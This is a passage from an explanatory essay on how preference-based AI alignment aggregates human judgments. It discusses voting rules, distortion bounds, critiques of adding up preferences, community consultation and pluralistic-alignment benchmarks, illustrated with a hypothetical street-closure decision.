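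If the developer removes Z, X beats Y 55 to 45, even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y and Z would not have won. The developer's choice of outputs to compare has therefore determined what the assistant will recommend.

The winner also depends on how often each answer appears. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version of the theorem, in which some answers can appear more often than others. In that version, Y wins if Z makes up more than a tenth of the answers drawn for comparison, and X wins if Z makes up less. A developer who generates the answers with a language model may never have checked Z's share, and paraphrases can inflate it. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

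Y is a reasonable result in itself, since all the raters put it first or second, while 45 put X last. The Borda count tends to favour this kind of compromise, and its critics say it therefore rewards blandness. Whether people would also be more satisfied with Y on average depends on how strongly they prefer one option to another, which rankings don't show.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to leave it out. The majority gains a little convenience, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college. The researchers show that preference learning ranks answers by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the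 same well-behaved distribution for every answer. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

They also note that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If 36 of the 55 supporters of closure falsely ranked Y last, Y would fall to 109 points and X would win with 110.

Real reward models can depart from the theorem because they use the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues report that a linear reward model, which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. An unrestricted Borda count would never do that.

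### Other ways to count

Some developers, including those on the public-space image project that Mushkani describes, take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. X then wins whether or not Z is on the list. This suits the 55 raters who want the street closed, but the other 45 get the answer they like least.

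Majority voting can also produce a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. C wins under the Borda count, A wins under instant run-off, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, and B wins under ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority. All three methods are respectable, so citing the vote alone would not explain any of the results.

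A training method called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't need to break the circle, because it lets the assistant vary its answers. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat, on average, in a pairwise vote. For the 23 voters, the assistant gives B in 7 runs out of 11, A in 3 and C, the Borda winner, in only 1. On Mill Street there is no circle, and the method always recommends X.

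Max-min training protects whichever group does worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use an algorithm to sort raters into groups, learn a reward model for each group, and train the language model to maximize the lowest group's reward. They prove that a single reward can serve a group worse as its share of the raters shrinks and its preferences diverge from everyone else's. In one test, most raters of film reviews wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted concise text. Training on a single reward produced very positive reviews without making them concise, and they report that max-min training did better.

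If Borda points measured satisfaction, X would leave 45 residents with 0, while Y would leave nobody with less than 1. Max-min would therefore choose Y if the assistant had to give everyone the same answer. It would still choose Y if 95 residents supported closure and only five opposed it, because group size doesn't affect the result. Max-min thus protects small minorities, including any that would block what nearly everyone else wants. It also assumes that the developer has drawn the groups sensibly and can compare one group's satisfaction with another's.

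A developer who worries mainly about dishonest raters could pick one rater at random and follow her preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of one that gives nobody a reason to lie. On Mill Street, it would choose X 55% of the time and Y 45% of the time.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose among such rules openly, drawing on social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions. In one proposal, several people rank the same answers, and the developer combines their rankings with a named voting rule before training a reward model. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the developer uses it to simulate a representative group and combines the ratings. In a third, the system holds a simulated election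 each time someone asks a question. All three are proposals for research, and the two that use simulation would repeat any mistakes the model makes about people it has little data on. The first looks the most practical for a city, because the city could publish both the jury's rankings and the rule.

### How much average welfare can be lost

None of these rules recovers Harsanyi's sum from comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far training can fall short of that sum. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the model achieves the best possible average for every population, while a distortion of 3 means it might deliver only a third of that.

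In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she chooses between answers according to her own Bradley–Terry model. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably her choices follow her utilities. At $\beta = 5$, someone whose utility is 1 for one answer and 0 for another picks the better one about 99 per cent of the time.

A case modelled on the one in their proof shows that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a fifth of residents get utility 1 from a plan that keeps the disabled parking on Mill Street, and nothing from any other plan. Everyone else gets 0.1 from each of the other plans and nothing from the parking plan. At $\beta = 5$, the minority nearly always votes for the parking plan. The majority has only a weak preference against it, so they vote for it about 38 per cent of the time. The overall vote is almost exactly even, but the parking plan has an average utility of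 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08. If each person supplies one comparison and every vote is even, no rule can tell which plan has the highest average utility.

From this kind of case, Gölz and colleagues derive a limit for any rule that uses one comparison per person. When there are many possible answers, it can't guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

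which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. The table gives their bounds for large $\beta$. The last column applies when developers keep the trained model close to its starting point, as they usually do.

| Method | Free to give any answer | Kept close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
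| RLHF | At least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

If the developer draws the two answers in a pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion may have no limit. The exponential result arises because raters mostly compare answers that the trained model will rarely give. The scores fit those comparisons well but can misjudge the answers the model does give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. Developers who collect data that way may avoid the worst case, but nobody has proved it.

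These figures are worst cases and don't measure the loss in any deployed assistant. They do favour Nash learning for a developer who aims for high average welfare. Another advantage is that the bounds don't grow with the number of possible answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that a language model, unlike an election, has an extremely large number of options to choose from.

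Collecting more information from each rater would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person can be enough to pursue other aims, such as an egalitarian one. How long someone takes to choose can also indicate how much they care.

A good average can hide a bad result for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best possible guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once. On Mill Street, these groups might be older residents, traders and wheelchair users, and someone would have to name them in advance.

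### What the developer can answer for

A developer can promise to count people by one of these rules, and the raters can hold the developer to that promise. To do so, they need to know the rule, who the raters were and how the developer chose the answers for comparison. They also need someone with access to the raw comparisons who could refit the scores without Z, or with the paraphrases merged, and report whether the recommendation changes. A recount would correct any counting mistake by the developer.

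The vendor has promised only to count correctly, which is much less than doing what residents want, though it may describe the promise that way. It keeps that promise whether a correct Borda count gives the 55 supporters of closure weekends only or a correct majority vote closes the street all week against the wishes of the other 45. Either side could object to the choice of rule, but the promise doesn't cover that.

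The wheelchair user may even have been one of the raters. If she compared X with Y once, the developer recorded a single choice, as it did for a neighbour who hardly cared. If no answer on the list proposed closing the street while keeping her parking space, she could not vote for one, and counting the votes again would not add that option.

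## What adding up preferences leaves out of what communities care about

The developer could add the wheelchair user's missing option to the next ballot, but some critics think that even a complete ballot, counted correctly, would miss part of what people care about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that preferences are evidence of what people value, but deny that an AI system should aim to satisfy as many of them as possible. They and other critics make several separate arguments, some much better than others.

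### Enjoying something and approving of it

"Preference" can mean at least three things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "elicited preferences" for whatever answers a developer collects while applying a training method. Welfare preferences concern only how an outcome affects the person who has them, and Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum applies most naturally to these. All-things-considered judgments also account for law, morality and other people's interests. A resident might look forward to drinking coffee on a car-free Mill Street but still think closing the street is wrong because disabled visitors would lose their parking.

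Suppose a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting every answer equally is a reasonable way to estimate how much immediate enjoyment the model would bring, but a poor way to find out whether the developer should release it, because users weren't asked that question.

Ratings of harmfulness raise a similar problem. Raters who score an answer for harm are judging whether it meets a standard, not saying what they would like. If most of them don't notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a majority vote will label those outputs harmless, and a model trained on those labels will hurt people most raters weren't thinking about.

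A defender of aggregation can reply that the developer should ask a better question and choose better judges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something close to this, though their proposals are still rules for combining people's judgments. They suggest selecting the raters whom a harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it. They would even consider giving all the weight to the strongest objector when raters disagree sharply. As with max-min training, one person could then block what nearly everyone else wants.

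Their proposal for copyright departs further from adding up preferences, because it would give copyright holders a veto. Suppose a writer loses 10 when the model copies her story, and each reader gains 0.1. In an equally weighted sum, 101 readers outweigh her. Giving her more weight only raises the number of readers needed to outweigh her, whereas a veto would hold against any number.

The distinction between kinds of preference is therefore useful for writing questions and interpreting the answers. It is a reason to stop adding up preferences only where someone has a claim, like the writer's, that other people's enjoyment shouldn't override.

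### The reasons behind a ranking

*Full-Stack Alignment* objects that preference rankings leave out people's reasons. In its example, one group defends free speech because it helps people find the truth and govern themselves, while another would limit harmful speech to protect dignity and safety. The two groups could argue about these reasons, and one might persuade the other. A system that records only rankings would show that the first group prefers free speech to moderation and the second prefers the reverse, just as it would show a disagreement about tea and coffee. It also couldn't distinguish a society's rejection of slavery from a change in taste.

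Economists and philosophers have tried to meet this kind of objection by correcting, or "laundering", preferences before counting them. They might exclude choices that people make because of an addiction, or ask what someone would want if she were free of biases. *Full-Stack Alignment* answers that somebody still has to decide which conditions distort a choice and what counts as full information, and that no ranking can settle this. That is true, but the objection is weaker than it sounds because thick models of value also need someone to decide what may count as a value. Both approaches therefore rely on ethical judgments from outside the data.

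The objection has more force when the department writes its ballot. Suppose two residents both rank "no change" first. One believes that ambulances couldn't get through a closed street, and the other sells furniture to customers who come by car. If the city installs barriers that ambulance crews can lower, the first resident no longer has a reason to object. The department could discover this by asking everyone to rank the options again on the assumption that ambulances can pass, but it would think to ask only if somebody had already mentioned ambulances. *Full-Stack Alignment* makes the more general point that a developer could ask for infinitely many comparisons, and needs some idea of what people value to choose a few.

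So the department needs people's reasons before it can ask them for a useful ranking. It may well need the ranking too, because the furniture seller and a café owner could understand each other perfectly and still want different things for the street. A vote is then a reasonable way to decide.

### A language that everyone gives up

The philosopher Charles Taylor argues that some goods are "irreducibly social". For Taylor, a common good in the strict sense is good "for us" rather than simply for me and for you (Hoipkemier 2018). A living language seems to be such a good, because nobody can hold a conversation alone.

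Imagine that 100 people speak a minority language, and a company offers them an assistant that works better in the dominant one. Each speaker gains 3 by using it in the dominant language. If more than half of them do so, the minority language fades from daily life and every speaker loses 5, whichever language she uses herself. Her options look like this:

| | Fewer than 50 others switch | More than 50 others switch |
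|---|---|---|
| She switches | 3 | −2 |
| She doesn't | 0 | −5 |

She is 3 better off in both columns if she switches, unless exactly 50 others have switched, because her switch would then cause the loss of 5. If the company asks the speakers one by one which language they want, all 100 choose the dominant one and each ends up at 3 − 5 = −2, whereas each would have been at 0 if nobody had switched.

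The company asked the wrong question, so this case doesn't count against adding up preferences. If it had asked whether the assistant should use the dominant language with everybody, each speaker would have compared −2 with 0 and said no. Adding up their utilities gives the same answer, because −200 is less than 0. The total would be higher, at 150, if exactly 50 people switched and the language survived, but neither question covers that plan, and someone would have to choose the 50.

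Asking about the policy has its own weakness. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) points out that people's views on a rule combine a prediction of its effects with a preference about those effects. A speaker who thinks the language has only a 50 per cent chance of fading expects 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 from the policy, so she votes for it. She would vote against it only if she put the chance above 60 per cent. A community could therefore vote for a policy that makes its language fade because its members misjudged the risk, even though they all cared about the language.

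Taylor would also object that the example treats the language as what economists call a public good, a benefit available to everyone that each person enjoys individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* contrasts public goods with the common good, and Taylor's argument depends on a similar contrast. According to Rothfork's course notes on Taylor's essay, *Notes, Questions & Answers*, he thinks it is confused to value a culture only as a means to good experiences. People couldn't have had those experiences any other way, because the culture supplies the understanding that makes them satisfying. A pun, for example, gives no pleasure to someone who doesn't know the language.

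A defender of adding up preferences can accept nearly all of this. A language needs a community, but it might still matter only because of what it does for the people who speak it. The loss of 5 could include the loss of puns, songs and a sense of belonging, even though these are social.

The defender has more trouble with the passage of time. Fifty years after the switch, the speakers' grandchildren may not want to learn the language, and a survey would find that nobody misses it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. If the language had survived, the same grandchildren might have valued it at 5 or more. The decision about the assistant therefore helps create the preferences by which people will later judge it, and adding up preferences can't determine which set should count. Ferdman (2017) raises a related problem in *Why the intrinsic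 value of public goods matters*, objecting that theories which rely on solidarity to provide goods such as the humanities and national parks ignore societies that have fragmented.

This much of Taylor's point still holds, but it doesn't prove that the language ought to survive, since the grandchildren might gain more from the dominant language than they lose. The speakers would still have to argue about what is worth passing on, and a survey couldn't settle that for them.

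### When majorities contradict each other

A community that states its reasons faces a problem that it could avoid by voting only on what to do. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. Suppose a panel of three decides whether the city should release an assistant to the public. All three agree that it should if the assistant is both useful and safe, and not otherwise.

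| | Useful? | Safe? | Therefore release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's judgments are consistent, but the panel as a whole believes that the assistant is useful and safe and that the city shouldn't release it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments for every combination of individual ones if it treats members alike and decides every proposition in the same way, from the members' judgments on that proposition alone.

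The panel could vote only on the release, as a defender of aggregation might suggest, and the result would be a clear 2–1 against. But the panel couldn't then tell the developer what to fix, because a majority thinks the assistant is useful and a majority thinks it is safe. If the panel instead voted on usefulness and safety and accepted whatever followed, it would release an assistant that two of its three members wanted to hold back.

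It could also require a majority of more than two-thirds for any judgment. Consistent members could then never produce this contradiction, because at least one of them would have to hold all three conflicting judgments. In a panel of three, however, this rule requires unanimity, which would leave this panel with no view on any of the questions.

The dilemma is real, but it doesn't support critics who want developers to collect reasons and principles instead of preferences. Any project that lets the public vote on principles one at a time has the same problem. For example, *CALMA* (2025) describes how Anthropic distilled a list of principles from public votes on the online platform Polis in Collective Constitutional AI. Different majorities could approve principles that conflict, even if every voter's own list was consistent.

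### Predicting a community and asking it

People may also care how a developer found out what they think. Two studies of communities show very different ways to do it.

For *STELA*, an early discussion-based study at Google DeepMind, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. There were two groups each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Experts on hate speech listed themes that mattered to each community. The researchers then generated conversations on those themes by having one chatbot try to provoke another, and picked examples that were neither clearly acceptable nor clearly toxic. Participants rated six to nine of these for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed the examples for 90 minutes, rating each one again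 afterwards.

In one conversation, the chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that, after five years in industry, they were ineligible for a scholarship because they were "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Two of the researchers turned comments like this into draft rules and merged those that overlapped. Four outside experts then checked the wording against what participants had said. One of the final 38 rules prohibits assuming anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions that the user hasn't stated.

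Bergman and colleagues compared these with rules that developers had published for three chatbots, all now old. They labelled each rule with the concern or concerns it addressed, and the table shows the percentage of labels in each set that went to each concern.

| Concern | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | Focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 10.6 |
| Impartiality | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 21.3 |
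| Humility | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Human rights | 11.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |

Some of the difference probably comes from the design. The researchers left out clearly toxic conversations to spare the participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for rules against toxicity. *CALMA* also notes that participants evaluated dialogues that researchers had curated on predefined themes. Bergman and colleagues did ask the first group from each community what was missing, and used the answers to prepare for the second. Even so, 44 people can't represent four large communities, and the study didn't oblige developers to adopt their rules.

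The discussions produced information that ratings alone would not have captured, including what to add to an incomplete answer. When a chatbot blamed the "digital divide" for the small number of African Americans in tech, one participant called the answer "partly correct" but said it left out that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools".

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, didn't ask the communities anything. They built 12,149 test items from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit, each with a post and about four comments on it, and treated the votes on the comments as a sign of what the community preferred. A language model wrote a profile of each community from its most popular posts. Lin and Wei then gave 17 models four tasks:

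- pick the comment that the community liked best;
- predict how its support was divided between the comments;
- write a reply in the community's manner;
- work out which community had produced a given pattern of votes.

DeepSeek-V3 did best at the first task, picking the favourite comment out of four 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Models did even worse at predicting the order of the comments, and none scored above 0.17 on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o identified the right community 84 per cent of the time, but it did nearly as well without seeing the votes, so it was probably recognising the topic or wording. Accuracy was lower for smaller communities. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

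A more accurate model would still predict votes, and votes on Reddit are a rough guide to what a community thinks. Reddit shows only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. In Lin and Wei's example, a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same score as one with 100 and 95. Lin and Wei estimate the hidden votes from this score and the upvote ratio for the whole post. Both comments would get the same estimate if they appeared under the same post, although the community is far more divided over the second.

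A benchmark of communities can measure how well a model predicts which comments a group will reward. A developer could use it to find the groups for which a model's predictions are little better than chance. The benchmark can't show that members want an assistant to speak for them, or that the comments they upvote resemble the advice they would want from one.

Members can also help design the test. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a way of testing healthcare chatbots in which community members and experts in the field shape both the data and the evaluation. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) evaluated AI-generated stories for five African communities. Representatives each rated 40 stories made for their own community, then met in 15 focus groups to explain why they had agreed or disagreed.

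Even if a model could predict every community's verdict perfectly, there would still be a reason to consult people. A council that could forecast an election perfectly would still have to hold it, because votes give someone the authority to govern as well as supplying information. A defender of adding up preferences could count people's wish for a say as one more preference, but a system can't satisfy that wish by predicting it, because people have a say only if someone asks them.

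Proposals to give people a say already exist. AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) argues that citizens, not corporations, should decide what "aligned" means. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a prototype process through which any group could shape an AI model by writing a constitution for it. A say can be anything from a suggestion to a veto, and an ordinary referendum gives people one by counting their preferences. Wanting a say is therefore a strong objection to replacing people with simulations of them, but not to counting their votes.

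### Agreeing on norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people with a stake in an AI system agree on norms for its role. They call this approach contractualist, after theories that base moral and political rules on agreement. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would refuse to harm other people on its user's behalf. For Mill Street, the parties might agree that the assistant must name every group that would lose access under a plan. The assistant would then have to mention the wheelchair user's parking space even if no plan on the ballot preserved it.

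Part of their argument is that the alternative, a single powerful AI system that infers the preferences of all humanity and tries to satisfy them in total, wouldn't work. The calculations would be intractable, they argue, and no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. It would also concentrate enormous power, and its creators might impose their own values on everyone else. These are good reasons not to build it, but they don't apply to smaller uses of preferences, such as a city asking residents to rank three plans for a street.

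People can agree on a norm without agreeing on how to compare every possible outcome. A cyclist and a shopkeeper could both accept that the assistant must give the source of its traffic figures. They are less likely to agree on a norm that settles whether to close the street, because each can see in advance which of them it would favor.

Before people can agree, someone has to decide who takes part. The candidates include residents, traders, commuters and disabled visitors from other towns for Mill Street, and grandchildren who haven't been born for the minority language. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what would make an agreement fair. On one view, it is fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting point. On a stricter view, which they lean towards, the norm must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose a deal takes away the wheelchair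 user's parking space but gives her slightly better kerbs. If the kerbs leave her better off overall, the deal passes the weaker test, but she could still reasonably reject it if the city could have kept her space with little burden on anyone.

The parties may also fail to agree, in which case Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use norms the parties would hypothetically accept. This would avoid much negotiation, but it has the same weakness as a perfect forecast, because someone else works out what people would say instead of asking them.

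They also point out that many systems barely affect outsiders, so each party can run its own. That would suit people who want different recipe assistants, but it would not help the 100 speakers, who each used the assistant as they liked and all ended up at −2. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think disagreement is most dangerous where one party's system could seriously harm others, and they hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards in those cases.

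Mill Street can't be both open and closed to cars. If the talks fail, it stays open, so drivers who like it that way have little reason to compromise. The city could set a deadline and hold a vote on the plans if there is no agreement by then. That would give the drivers a reason to bargain, but the city would have to announce beforehand which plans would be on the ballot and how it would count the votes.

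## Matching the answers of a population

Before the city holds a vote on Mill Street, it may want to know what people think, and a developer could build an assistant to tell it. The assistant would represent people's disagreement, so it wouldn't need a rule for turning rankings into a winner. Sorensen and colleagues formally define three ways it could represent that disagreement.

### Three targets for one question

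Take a contested question $x$. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A developer may rule out some answers on other grounds, such as safety. The set of reasonable answers, $W(x)$, is the Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model $M$ is then:

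- Overton-pluralistic if $M(x) = W(x)$, so that its response contains all the reasonable answers and no others;
- steerably pluralistic, for a set of attributes $A$, if its response $M(x,a)$ faithfully reflects whichever attribute $a$ the user specifies, such as a value, a school of thought or a group;
- distributionally pluralistic, for a population $G$, if it is as likely to give any answer as $G$ is.

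*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50 per cent of people want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access.

| Target | What the assistant does | What would show that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions in one reply | People who hold each position find it there, and nothing is invented |
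| Steerable | Argues consistently from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | The reply fits independent evidence of what that priority implies |
| Distributional | Recommends the three options in about 50, 30 and 20 of every 100 runs | A survey of the population gives the same shares |

An assistant that lists all three positions every time never recommends one, so its recommendations can't match the survey.

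Testing for Overton pluralism takes two measurements. Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the share of people's positions that appear in the reply, and validity as the share of positions in the reply that people actually hold. If the assistant lists all three positions that people hold and two that nobody holds, its coverage is 100 per cent but its validity is 60 per cent. A developer who measured only coverage could improve the score by making the assistant list more positions. Even a valid list can create a false balance between a well-supported view and a fringe one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each has.

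The common mistake in judging steering is to count any change as a success. Suppose 60 per cent of residents over seventy want to keep cars on Mill Street. The assistant normally recommends this in 40 runs out of 100, but when told to answer as someone over seventy, it does so in 95. The change is in the right direction, but it widens the gap between the assistant and the residents from 20 points to 35. Wu and Bodhwani propose subtracting the new gap from the old one, which gives −15 here, and counting only a positive result as progress. They would also ask questions on which the groups agree, because an assistant that answers these differently for each group is relying on a stereotype.

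*POW* (2025) reports that most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that were liberal but economically right-wing. A developer might defend excluding authoritarian positions on safety grounds, but liberal, economically right-wing views are ordinary in many democracies.

A simple measure of error for distributional pluralism is the total variation distance, the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the population's distribution. A small distance can hide a serious omission. If people split 70–20–10 between three answers and the model splits 70–30–0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer held by one person in ten. The result also depends on whether the tester uses the probabilities the model assigns to the options, the answers it gives over many runs, or the percentages it states when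 asked. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these as the same thing. For example, an assistant could correctly state that 20 per cent of people want no change but never recommend that option itself.

### Whether training narrows the answers

Pretraining on internet text teaches a model to predict what people wrote. If 30 per cent of writers give a certain answer to a question, the model predicts best by giving that answer about 30 per cent of the time. RLHF instead rewards high-scoring answers, so it does not train the model to keep those proportions. Sorensen and colleagues therefore suspected that standard alignment could reduce distributional pluralism.

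The experiment compared models from the LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 families before and after alignment, using questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality test. The measure was Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. On the survey questions, Gemma's distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after alignment, and that of the larger LLaMA 2 model rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart, about half the distance between either aligned model and the Americans.

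GPT-3 was the exception. The distance between its answers and those of Americans rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and its answers on the personality test moved closer to people's. However, Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that they were comparing the same model before and after alignment. They presented the results as initial support for their suspicion and called for larger tests.

These models are now several generations old. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent studies show models trained on preferences still systematically favour certain positions on subjective questions. This fits the earlier finding, but it doesn't show how far current models' answers are from those of any particular population.

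Developers now have methods designed to match a population's answers. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no alignment procedure designed to reproduce a population's distribution, but Wu and Bodhwani list several, including methods that train directly on the distribution of survey answers. Developers have to hold back some questions to test whether such training carries over to new ones.

A narrow spread of answers is sometimes appropriate. If nearly everyone in a population agrees, a model that matches the population should nearly always give their shared answer. For customer support, a company would probably want consistent answers rather than a faithful sample of public opinion.

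### Naming the population

Wu and Bodhwani write the condition for distributional pluralism as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and the right side is the share of people in group $g$ who give it. A vendor who doesn't name $g$ hasn't made a claim that anyone can test.

The choice of group matters even when a model matches the overall figures exactly. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities, which leaves the overall figure at 0.5. On Mill Street, the groups might be drivers and cyclists, and option A might be to keep the street open to cars.

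| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cyclists | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the department checked only the total, it would find no error. But if it asked what drivers thought, the assistant would tell it that most of them wanted cars off the street. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and don't claim to have found a model that does it.

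The department could check each group separately, but estimates for small groups are unreliable. If a random sample of 1,200 residents splits evenly, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If only 20 of them use wheelchairs and those 20 also split evenly, the margin for wheelchair users is about 22 points, so the true share in favour of closure could be anywhere from 28 to 72 per cent. The city would have to survey more wheelchair users to tell whether the assistant represents them accurately.

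Wu and Bodhwani also looked at which populations researchers have used. They collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, published up to mid-October 2026. Only 29 met their requirement of both a pluralistic target and a real human population to judge it against. The table has 38 entries because some of these works appear in more than one cell.

| | Whole population | Countries and regions | Subgroups |
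|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

By these criteria, none of the works tested whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup. An assistant could present a single "disabled residents' view" of Mill Street and leave out their disagreements, and no evaluation in the collection is designed to catch this. The counts depend on one search, and no second coder checked the classifications. The count for steering towards a whole population is zero partly because of how the category is defined, since a model can be steered towards a value without naming any population.

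Datasets of human feedback have become larger and record more about who gave it. PRISM, from 2024, links participants' profiles to their feedback on individual conversations with models, so researchers can see who preferred what. The 2025 Community Alignment study involved 15,000 people in five countries. Wu and Bodhwani cite it in discussing how participants can't choose a view that none of the answers offered expresses, a problem that recruiting more people can't fix. The wheelchair user had the same problem when no plan on the ballot kept her parking space.

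The definition of a population also needs a date. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant gradually updates its estimate of the user's values, while its advice pulls the user back towards that estimate. When social conditions change, a strong pull can keep people attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. The pull is an assumption of the model, so the simulation doesn't show that real assistants have this effect. The risk is still a reason for the city not to rely on a 2026 survey in 2031, especially if residents have been asking the assistant for advice in the meantime.

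### How many views models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by asking people whether they could find their own view in a model's answer. The study recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, 15 about political issues and 45 from PRISM. For each question, participants wrote their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

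The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group gave the model's answer an average rating of at least 4. The model's score is the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions.

One question was whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and the voting revealed six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the call for stricter laws (61 per cent of people) and a mixed position (5 per cent), would score 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a score weighted by the share of people who hold each viewpoint, which would be 0.66 for the same answer. The unweighted score is more useful for a city worried about overlooking small groups.

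The eight models' unweighted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. The weighted scores averaged 0.48, below the 0.52 that a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Only DeepSeek V3 scored above 0.52. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more within large groups, making an average of 4 harder to reach, so the models may cover majority views better than the weighted scores imply.

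All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and their rankings differed between sets of questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but had the lowest weighted score on those from PRISM. The benchmark also measures coverage but not validity, so adding positions that nobody holds doesn't lower a model's score.

Political neutrality is a different goal from coverage, since a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. This is weak evidence, because with only seven models a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

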